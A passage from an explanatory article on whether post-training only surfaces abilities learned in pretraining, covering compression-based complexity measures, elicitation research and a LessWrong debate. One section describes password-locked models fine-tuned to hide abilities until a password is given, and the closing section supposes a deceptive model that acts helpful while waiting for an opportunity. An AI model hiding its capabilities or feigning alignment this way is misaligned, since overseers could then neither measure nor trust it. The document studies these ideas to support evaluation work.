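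The program stores its text in compressed form and uses the language model to decompress it. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

The length of a text in bits therefore roughly measures how much of it the model cannot predict. The worked solution to the egg problem begins "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs". A model that can multiply seven by twelve will give "84" a very high probability once it has read the problem, so encoding the number takes a small fraction of a bit. With a model that cannot multiply, it might take six or seven bits. Encoding the wrong answer "91" would take several bits with any model and many more with a good one.

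To compare the three kinds of program, suppose the model has 128 weight matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, and the task is again word problems. These sizes are invented but realistic.

The prompt contains two worked problems of 150 tokens each. If encoding them with the model takes an average of 1.5 bits per token, they take up 450 bits. With the script, the program comes to 4,154 bits.

The training set contains 1,000 such problems, or 150,000 tokens. The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it and then uses the trained model to decompress the next batch. Later batches need fewer bits per token as the model learns what such problems look like. If the average is one bit per token, the training set takes up 150,000 bits.

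The adapter has a rank of 1, the smallest that LoRA allows. For each matrix, it stores one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, and LoRA adds their product to the original weights. That makes 8,192 numbers per matrix and 1,048,576 in all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 bits for each number in an ordinary adapter.

| What the program stores | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two worked problems | 300 tokens × 1.5 bits | 450 bits (56 bytes) |
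| Training set of 1,000 problems | 150,000 tokens × 1 bit | 150,000 bits (19 kilobytes) |
| Rank-1 adapter | 1,048,576 numbers × 16 bits | 16.8 million bits (2.1 megabytes) |

The adapter is over a hundred times as large as the training set, even though someone could have produced it by training on those examples. So counting changed parameters can greatly overestimate how much information fine-tuning added.

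Only the finished program counts towards the length. The developer can search through thousands of prompts for the best one, and the program can run for any amount of time, without adding bits.

### What the measurements show

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The developers of these models published the training data and code as well as the weights. In most experiments, the team used the version of each model saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining.

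They chose three tasks: GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. For GSM8K, they took training examples from MetaMath, an extended set of 395,000 problems. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. IFEval has no training set, so they had a reasoning version of Olmo3 32B answer 15,000 similar prompts ten times each, and kept 37,000 answers that followed the instructions.

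They then built programs of many lengths. Some contained only a prompt, some between 8 and 32,768 training examples or the full training set, and others adapters or a complete set of new weights. They kept each program unless another was at least as short and scored at least as well. The remaining programs form a curve showing the best score they found at each length.

With no adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Some points on the curves for pretrained models are:

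| Pretrained model | Task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6%, its best | 5 million bits |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4%, its best | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits |
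| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 68.5%, its best | 25 million bits |

A script that only runs the base model takes 2,952 bits. The program in the first row, which gets Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, is only 1,406 bits longer. The difference is 176 bytes, about the length of a sentence.

Llama 3 8B also solves over half of these problems when its prompt contains a few worked examples, which makes the result less surprising. The low starting scores also come from a minimal prompt, which gives a base model little indication that it should work through the problem and then stop. The measurement adds the size, in bits, of the hint that raises those scores.

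The best-performing programs mostly contain prompts at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and adapters or other new weights at the longest. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis are therefore compatible. A prompt works best when the program is limited to a few hundred bits, but training does better when the program can be a million bits long.

The team also tested the same methods on three versions of a model: one with random weights, the pretrained one and the post-trained one. With random weights, nothing they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The post-trained models scored higher and, more importantly, gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, whereas the pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good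 performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with much shorter programs. They offer this as a precise meaning for the idea that post-training surfaces what a model already learned.

This conclusion needs care because, as the team points out, the post-training data of both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval. If a model has practised a task, information about that task has moved from the program to the weights. The same drop in complexity would occur if post-training had taught the model something new. For example, a program needs about 33 bits to supply a random ten-digit telephone number, but none once the model has been taught the number. The team tested two further tasks to separate out the effect of practice, but their stated conclusions rest mainly on GSM8K and IFEval.

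Post-training may not have caused the whole change either. If the pretrained versions in this comparison also come from the end of the first training stage, the change includes any effects of the later pretraining stages. Those stages used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3 7B, compared with 37.5 billion and 45 billion tokens for post-training.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs the team built for the pretrained model came close to 82.8%. Their method gives no way to tell whether they missed a short program that would reach that score or whether post-training supplied something that would take a great many bits to specify.

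### How far off the figures could be

No procedure can compute the complexity of every task, for the same reason that none can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Researchers can only find programs that perform the task, and the length of each is an upper bound on the task's complexity. Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that the shortest is no longer than that, but the shortest might be much shorter. This matters for whether the method could refute the hypothesis.

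Some of the bounds are probably very loose. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is about the size of all 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, so the program contains an entire fine-tuned model and doesn't need the pretrained one. But the team produced such weights by training on the MetaMath problems, and they estimated that the whole dataset compresses to about 30 million bits. That is only about 76 bits per problem, presumably because many are variations on the 7,500 original GSM8K problems. If the training is exactly repeatable, a program that stored the data and repeated the training would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. So 50 billion bits is a poor guide to how much information SmolLM3 lacked.

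The lengths of adapters are also too high, because counting 16 bits per parameter overstates what an adapter can hold by a factor of about five to eight. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits that no model could have predicted. LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small model with 2.2 million parameters, and 2.0 to 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models, though training on the Qwen models had not quite levelled off.

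David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, went further by compressing finished adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. They measured improvement by how well the model predicted held-out answers. A Qwen2.5-7B adapter trained on mathematics problems needed only 0.41 bits for each of its original numbers. At that rate, the 16.8 million bits in the invented example would shrink to about 430,000.

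The results of David and colleagues also support measuring complexity relative to a particular model. They trained seven models on the same three datasets, and the dataset that took the fewest bits to store varied between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, needed 1.03 bits per number for the mathematics adapter, over twice as many as the general model. This is compatible with a specialised model needing less new information to reach a given score, because they measured the size of each model's own improvement, not the bits needed to bring every model to the same score. A specialised model might have only the difficult improvements left to make. They also stress that a different compression method could give different rates.

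Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to tighten their own bounds with a program that stored a few training examples and adjustable weights for how much each batch counts. The program did not improve on the existing curves. They say they can't tell whether this is because the curves are already close to the truth or because this particular method failed.

The choice of machine also matters when programs are this short. In theory, changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed 4,358 bits. Every program in the study would be much longer, for example, if the libraries counted towards its length. The difference in length between two programs on the same machine is therefore more informative than either length alone.

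Their version of the hypothesis also leaves open how small b and how high δ must be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cut-off, so they report the whole curve instead of setting a threshold for "superficial". One reader could call Olmo3 32B's 72.2% with 545 bytes a clear success for the hypothesis, while another could point out that even the longest programs did not eliminate the remaining errors.

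The other gap is that they did not measure C(T at δ), the complexity of the task without any model, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems or translates French from scratch. This program is probably long. The failure of the random-weight models is consistent with that, though it shows only that these training methods did not work without pretraining. But the amount of information a model contains about a task is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and its complexity with it, and only the second has been estimated. The same problem affects the team's suggestion of using their measure to find out how much an openly released model would help someone with a dangerous task.

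### What a few hundred bytes can contain

The short programs can't contain most of the correct answers. GSM8K's test has 1,319 problems, and a number up to 1,023 takes ten bits to write. The program that scores 72.2% adds 1,406 bits (176 bytes) to a bare script, enough for about 140 answers, or around a tenth of the test. Olmo3 32B must therefore have worked out most of its correct answers by some general method, and the added 176 bytes are hardly enough to explain English and arithmetic. This supports the central idea of the hypothesis even if a shorter program exists, since a shorter one would hold even less information.

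The added bits may supply knowledge rather than format. Suppose a model fails to name Palikir as the capital of Micronesia but gives the name a probability of one in a thousand. A program needs only about ten more bits to supply that fact, which raises the score on the question from 0 to 100%. Supplying thousands of unrelated facts would take a long program, but a task may depend on very few.

A short program can also contain a method. Suppose a model always tries to undo a 20% discount by adding 20% to the sale price. The instruction "To undo a discount, divide by the fraction that remains" takes perhaps fifty bits and would correct the model's answer to every such problem. A teacher would say that a pupil who learned this rule had learned something about percentages. Under the definition of task complexity, the instruction counts the same as "Show your working" if both have the same length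 and raise the score by the same amount.

Format, on the other hand, can take many bits. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, where many of the instructions are about format, five times as many as it needed on GSM8K. Both figures are upper bounds at different levels of performance, so the ratio means little. Still, nothing in the results suggests that format takes few bits and reasoning takes many.

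One of David and colleagues' experiments shows how little the size of an update reveals about what it does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems paired with the correct final answer but with reasoning from a different problem, and its GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the resulting adapter heavily, making the program much shorter, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than before any training. How they allocated the bits also mattered. An adapter cut down to a single direction scored 81.4% with one bit per number and 39.6% with 16. Much of the recovery came from making the update weaker. The part of the update that helped may well have been something closer to format. It can hardly have been sound reasoning about particular problems, since the training examples contained none. The researchers had to take the adapter apart to learn even this much, and could not have learned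 it from the adapter's length.

A small amount of training can also change how a model uses information it already has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied whether models can tell German texts written by people from those written by an AI. Simple classifiers could detect the difference from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers were often reversed. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The paper mentions the bits measure only in passing, but the labels amount to at most 2,000 bits, not counting the texts themselves, since each label is either "human" or "AI". This signal, about the same size as the GSM8K hint, improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on chat messages. The training changed whether answers were correct, not just their style, and the model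 did not need to learn the distinction from scratch.

The definition also puts no limit on how long a program may run. A program that contains only the rules of chess can play against itself until it becomes a strong player, so chess is not a complex task by this measure, however much the program has to learn. Similarly, a short program could give a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and train it by trial and error for months. As Tan and colleagues note, other researchers have argued that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per attempt. The resulting model might have skills that the pretrained model lacked in every ordinary sense, even though the program was short. A short program alone therefore doesn't prove that the pretrained model already had the ability. This doesn't undermine the results for programs that only add a prompt, because those programs involve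 no training.

The measurements also concern how little information would be enough to adapt a model, not how much post-training actually adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues blur this distinction in their lay summary, where they say their result grounds the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". Training a model on 37.5 billion tokens may add a great deal that no single benchmark requires.

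Tan and colleagues tested what fine-tuning stores in practice by planting secret numbers in the answers of some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced the secret by chance and so never received a reward for it. Even when the two methods reached the same accuracy at adding three-digit numbers, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. The shortest program for addition would contain none of that information.

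## Whether drawing out a latent ability counts as superficial

Some researchers, including Lambert, think that post-training mostly draws on what a base model can already do, but do not consider it superficial. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He treats the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for this theory, but thinks the effect on the model is far from superficial.

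Lambert compares post-training to Formula 1. Teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from changing the chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose second version raised his team's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while most of the pretraining stayed the same. He counts everything after the bulk of pretraining as post-training, including a final stretch of training on high-quality web text, so some of those 13 points may come from what others would call pretraining.

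Lambert's main evidence is reinforcement learning. Developers used to teach models mathematics with millions of worked solutions, and now a few thousand problems and a reward for correct answers take a model further. Lambert infers that the training reinforces behaviour that was latent after pretraining. He grants that post-training can also teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He advises assuming that the model encountered the skill in pretraining, which is a sensible rule of thumb but isn't evidence that the skill came from there.

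Lambert's position is consistent, because where an ability came from is a separate question from how large the change is or how much effort it takes. The addition that took Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K had a large effect but was only 176 bytes, so most of the ability must have come from the model. Telling a model a new telephone number is just as small a change, but the number was not in the model before. A laboratory might also spend months on reinforcement learning to make a model regularly produce a kind of proof that it already produced on rare occasions. Zhou and colleagues define their hypothesis by where abilities come from, while the word "superficial" suggests that the change is small.

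### Why "already present" needs a budget

Claiming that an ability came from pretraining requires a test of whether the base model has it. Being able to produce the right answer is too weak a test, because a language model gives almost every string some probability and would eventually write almost any proof, program or poem if given unlimited attempts.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, its chance of writing the 17-token solution to the coat problem discussed earlier is about one in 4 × 10⁷⁶. The chance isn't zero, but nobody would say that UNIFORM can work out a discount. Without a limit on the number of attempts, every ability is latent in every model.

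With a limit, the verdict depends on where it is set. If a model has probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, the probability of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

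Someone who tests a model once will report that it lacks the ability, while someone who tests the same model 4,000 times will almost certainly report that it has the ability.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Given 4,000 attempts at each problem, it would "solve" 98% of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore checked the working as well as the answers for some hard problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They looked at 2024 AIME problems that a base model solved in under 5% of attempts, and the model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Those successes were not just luck, though six problems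 is a very small sample.

### Behaviour within reach and out of reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation when post-training makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creation when it adds new behaviours to the set.

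They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | The base model | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Make it dependable |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | Make the rare behaviour common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Cannot reliably get through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Preserve partial progress, for example with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
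| Unsupported | Gives it no usable probability | Bring in new information or a different way of learning |

Much instruction following and formatting belongs in the first regime. The second is easy to mistake for creation because the gains can be so large. Li and Liu explain why with a standard result about reinforcement learning that includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(a) is the base model's probability of answer a, R(a) is the reward for it and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has probabilities q such that

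q(a) / q(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

Suppose the model that is right once in 1,000 attempts receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula raises its accuracy from 0.1% to 13% when β is 0.2, and to 96% when β is 0.1. The training only multiplies the odds of an answer the model already gave occasionally, but on a benchmark it would look as if a new ability had suddenly appeared.

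The formula describes the end of a perfect training run, but an actual run can reward the right answer only after the model produces it. The model above would produce it about four times in 4,000 attempts. UNIFORM also has a positive chance of solving the coat problem, so in theory a small enough β would make that solution common too, but no training run would find it. This gives the budget a natural scale, because rewards alone cannot amplify a behaviour that is too rare to turn up in training.

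The third regime is the hardest to classify. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,024 tries, which is rare but within reach. With thirty steps, it will succeed about once in a billion tries. But if a checker approves each step before the model goes on, the model needs an average of two attempts per step, or 60 in all. If training uses such a checker to bring the solution within reach, Li and Liu would count that training as creation. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the base model already got each step right half the time.

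Their distinction also depends on the compute budget. If more compute becomes available, a result that counted as creation can become elicitation without any change to the model or its training. They acknowledge this, and that the regions also depend on the base model, the sampling method and the way of judging answers. They don't claim that accessible support has one correct estimate. The fourth regime is also an idealisation, because they define it by a probability of zero, which the usual way of turning scores into probabilities never produces.

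Still, the framework is useful because it doesn't classify training by the name of the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can produce behavior a model would not have reached by itself, while reinforcement learning that stays near the base model may only amplify existing behavior.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than that in practice. Yue and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using openly released models and recipes. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that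 this training helps models find their existing solutions more efficiently but does not let them solve new problems, and that it makes them lose some solutions. They limit the claim to the methods of the time and call for better exploration and longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in response that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. Li and Liu agree that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they attribute this to the search, interaction or new information that comes with the reward. On that view, both sides could be right about the training they studied.

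### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

Nobody knows for certain which abilities an ordinary model had before fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned the locked models further, without the password, to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

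For programming and mathematics, a handful of good demonstrations was usually enough to recover nearly all of the latent ability, and one often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer contains more information than the choice of a letter. With four options, a letter carries at most two bits. When the demonstrations were flawed or the model could not imitate them well, it fell short of its full performance however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often recover the ability without good demonstrations, as long as someone could tell good answers from bad.

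A little training is often enough to bring out an ability a model already has. But it can also add something new, as the telephone number example shows, so an ability that appears after a little training wasn't necessarily there before.

Another of their results is better evidence for latency. Fine-tuning on one task could restore abilities that the team had locked separately, even those locked with a different password. Demonstrations of one skill can hardly teach a model another, so the second skill must already have been there. One could apply the same reasoning to an ordinary base model by checking whether training improves skills that the examples don't demonstrate.

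These models are artificial, and an ability that researchers hid by fine-tuning may be easier to uncover than one that a base model has never clearly shown. Greenblatt and colleagues partly answer this worry by locking some models from the start of training, with broadly similar results. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of recovering abilities hidden with a new training method. It reports that fine-tuning was the most effective, that giving worked examples in the prompt and supplying the start of the answer did reasonably well, and that intervening on the model's internal activations was not effective.

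Greenblatt and colleagues also offer an informal definition, under which a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French dictionary in the prompt is not. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored about 56% on grade-school problems with five worked examples in the prompt. Those examples could have taught it something, but are very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so by this definition it already had much of its grade-school mathematical ability.

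### Measuring what a model absorbs

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike propose using the course of training to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of useful information the model absorbed in a particular training run, whereas task complexity is the minimum needed.

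Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, compressed with the model's current predictions as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs, and after each answer both of them update their copies in the same way. The total number of bits she sends is

MDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on example i, and ℓ is the number of bits it needs to encode the answer yᵢ to the question xᵢ. Some of these bits would be necessary even with the finished model θ*, which still makes errors. Subtracting them gives

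EDL = MDL − n × L(θ*)

where n is the number of examples and L(θ*) is the average number of bits the finished model needs for an answer it has not seen.

If the answers are coin flips, a well-calibrated model needs one bit to encode each answer during training and each new answer afterwards, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorised every flip in its training data, but EDL doesn't count this learning because it doesn't help the model predict new flips.

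A hypothetical case shows how the measure could distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Two models each need 3.2 bits per answer before they can do a task and 0.2 bits afterwards. One can do the task after a single example, because it only has to learn which of its existing skills to use, while the other needs 60 examples.

| Training examples | EDL per example, quick model | EDL per example, slow model |
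|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 bits | 0 |
| 30 | 0.1 bits | 0 |
| 60 | 0.05 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 100 | 0.03 bits | 1.8 bits |

The two models were equally bad at the start and are equally good after 100 examples, but the quick one absorbed 3 bits in total and the slow one 180. Donoway and colleagues expect real training to show a similar pattern. Elicitation should have a small total, with each additional example adding less on average, while teaching should have a large total, and the average may rise before it falls.

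They explain the rise with a version of the coupon collector's problem. Suppose a task depends on 50 separate facts and each training example shows one at random. It takes about 225 examples on average for all 50 to appear, and the model cannot handle the whole task until then.

The two patterns may differ less than they seem to. If the quick model had needed four examples instead of one, its average would also have risen before it fell, but anyone who started measuring at ten examples would have missed the rise. In this simple case, eliciting an ability differs from teaching it only in finishing sooner. A difference in kind would have to come from how language models learn, which only experiments can show.

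Donoway and colleagues also discuss how one example can be enough. If a model is asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4", call it a simple addition problem or write "2 × 2", and one demonstration shows which response is wanted. They also say that a label with little entropy can carry many bits about the underlying rule. This can be true of a single surprising label but not of labels on average, because the average information a label carries about the rule cannot exceed the label's entropy. One demonstration can settle a lot mainly because it is a whole text rather than a single yes or no.

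One of their simplified models assumes that a language model needs little information to learn format and learns it quickly, but needs more data to learn capability. They therefore recommend scoring only the answer, so that early progress on format doesn't obscure progress on capability. The IFEval results suggest that the assumption won't hold for every format.

The paper is theoretical, but it previews experiments on Llama, Qwen and other models. In the most telling one, the team first taught a model multiplication in operator notation. A later task that would otherwise have required teaching then looked like elicitation, and needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the information. This is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. It also shows that a latent ability can come from earlier fine-tuning, so a low EDL does not prove that the ability came from pretraining.

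*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments using the same measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts trained parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, not much more than the GSM8K hint. But a large part of the improvement took a hundred times as many parameters, so the first half of a gain may be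 easier to elicit than the rest.

EDL has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. It depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can change the result. It covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning, which is where Lambert finds his best evidence. It measures how much better a model predicts, but not whether the improvement comes from understanding the task or from exploiting some regularity in the data.

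### What it takes to have a capability

Philosophers often start from the idea that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to language models without assuming that a model has intentions. They say a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to do a task, in their sense, when its output is best explained as directed at that task.

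One proposed way to test whether a model is using an ability is to change the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. If it answers "57" because the prompt told it to give that answer to every question, it fails the test even though its original answer was correct.

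In the egg problem, the base model answered 17 by itself and the correct 15 when its reply began with "Seven boxes hold". Changing the opening changes the background conditions, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. One right answer isn't enough to show that the model has the ability, but we can test for it by varying the problem. With 14 broken eggs instead of nine, the answer should become 14, and if only the shop is changed to a bakery, it should stay at 15. If the model passes such tests on many problems, it had the ability before anyone trained it to show its working.

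The account also separates two cases that get the same pass@k score. Suppose two models each solve a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The first drifts into other text in all but one of every 500 attempts, but when it does work on the problem, it is right half the time. The second works on the problem every time and almost always fails. For any number of attempts, the two models have the same chance of producing a correct answer. But if being right half the time is reliable enough, then by this account only the first model has the ability. Post-training would only have to get the first model to attempt the problem, but it would have to improve the second model's attempts.

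This seems close to what Zhou and colleagues meant, and it fits the idea that post-training changes which kind of text a model writes and not how well it writes each kind. Harding and Sharadin similarly think RLHF leaves most abilities intact, including harmful ones, and changes how often a model tries to use them. They say worked examples in a prompt also help get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

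The account does not specify how reliable a model has to be, so people can still disagree about a base model that solves 56% of GSM8K. Another difficulty is a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they suggest counting only actions that are practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the actions are. This again leaves open how improbable an action can be before it no longer counts.

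They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the base model, so its success does not automatically count as the base model's. Success after fine-tuning with little compute is only indirect evidence that the base model had the ability, though they suggest the compute required could be a natural measure of how hard the ability was to draw out.

### The case for yes and the case for no

Those who consider drawing out a latent ability superficial can argue that the word describes what post-training adds, not how much it improves performance. If a hint of a few hundred bytes enables a model to solve most of a set of word problems, the model already had nearly everything it needed to solve them. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models show that a large rise in performance can come from an ability the model already had, so a large gain doesn't count against this view.

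This argument is convincing when a good prompt achieves most of what training does, but weaker when training is long and the base model succeeds only after thousands of attempts.

The argument that drawing out a latent ability is not superficial starts from what people normally mean by an ability. Someone who gets one long division problem in a thousand right cannot do long division, and if a course raised their accuracy to 96%, we would not say it had changed their style. Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and a user who could always do that would need the model less. On this view, reliability is a large part of ability, and post-training supplies it.

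If the thirty-step solution was already latent because the model could assemble it from steps it sometimes gets right, then by the same reasoning a student who has learned the axioms and the rules of inference already has all the theorems. Mathematicians do not regard finding a proof as superficial just because each line follows from the one before. Most of the work is finding the right combination of steps, and the length of the finished program does not show how much searching that took.

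## Whether the hypothesis can be shown to be false

No experiment can count against the claim that abilities come from pretraining if any improvement from training can be described as drawing out a latent ability. Zhou and colleagues instead tested the corollary, which they could do by counting examples and comparing answers. Their experiment therefore bears on the hypothesis only through the link between the two claims, which is weaker than it looks.

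### From the hypothesis to the corollary and back

To get from the hypothesis to the corollary, Zhou and colleagues also need the unstated premise that a model can learn the relevant style from few examples. With H for the hypothesis, P for this premise and C for the corollary, the argument is:

H and P together imply C

If a small set of examples is not enough, then the hypothesis or the other premise behind the prediction is false, and the experiment doesn't show which. If a small set is enough, the hypothesis may still be false, because something else might explain the result.

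A success can still make the hypothesis more likely. By Bayes' rule,

odds of H after the success = odds of H before × P(C | H) / P(C | not H)

Suppose a thousand examples have a 90% chance of being enough if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by nine. But if models also learn new skills quickly, the chance could be 60% even if the hypothesis is false, and a success would multiply the odds by only 1.5. LIMA does not estimate the chance of success if the hypothesis is false, so its claim that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis depends on an unstated assumption that models learn new skills slowly.

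*Continually self-improving AI* makes the same inference from its success with 1,000 reasoning examples. It adds that no amount of post-training "can elicit a capability that was never acquired during pretraining". This is true by definition, because eliciting a capability means drawing out an existing one. The interesting claim would be that post-training cannot teach a new capability, but success with 1,000 examples is weak evidence for that.

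The number of training examples is also an unreliable test of whether a model already had an ability, since an existing ability can take many examples, or different ones, to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models certainly had the hidden abilities, yet some needed a few hundred examples to recover them. LIMA's thousand examples did not bring out arithmetic that Llama 3 8B could do with a good prompt.

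A model can also learn something new from very little text. Suppose someone invents a chess variant in which knights move like kings, after the model's pretraining has ended. If the model already plays chess, it may be able to play legal moves in the variant from a one-sentence description of the change.

### A dispute on LessWrong

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes both the LIMA paper and the hypothesis. Its author liked the idea but found the results unimpressive. The post objects that the headline figure of 43% against GPT-4 includes ties, and that the judges preferred LIMA's answer in only 18% of cases. Using a simple statistical model to divide up the ties, it estimates that LIMA would win 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. With this correction, LIMA looks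 much less competitive with the best models of the time, but it still beats DaVinci003, which was the surprising part of the original result.

The author also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for not running standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A commenter replied that MMLU measures capabilities, which the usual alignment training is very unlikely to improve. The hypothesis predicts that training on LIMA's examples will leave the MMLU score unchanged, so only a large increase could have counted against it.

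The disagreement about the hypothesis itself began with safety. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, including 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent. The post objects that Zhou and colleagues chose most of these prompts themselves and did not run the same test on Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

The post then argues that the hypothesis is "probably false", because simple fine-tuning or prompting cannot ensure that a model never gives harmful or deceptive responses. A base model has learned to write like many kinds of author, some of them malicious. A helpful author would write a thousand helpful answers, but so would a deceptive author waiting for an opportunity. Both fit the examples equally well, so the examples don't change the odds between them.

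A commenter objected that the hypothesis isn't about "ensuring" anything and that the argument "reads like a non-sequitur". The author answered that the hypothesis would be false if the corollary were false, "regardless of what exactly the authors mean by the Hypothesis".

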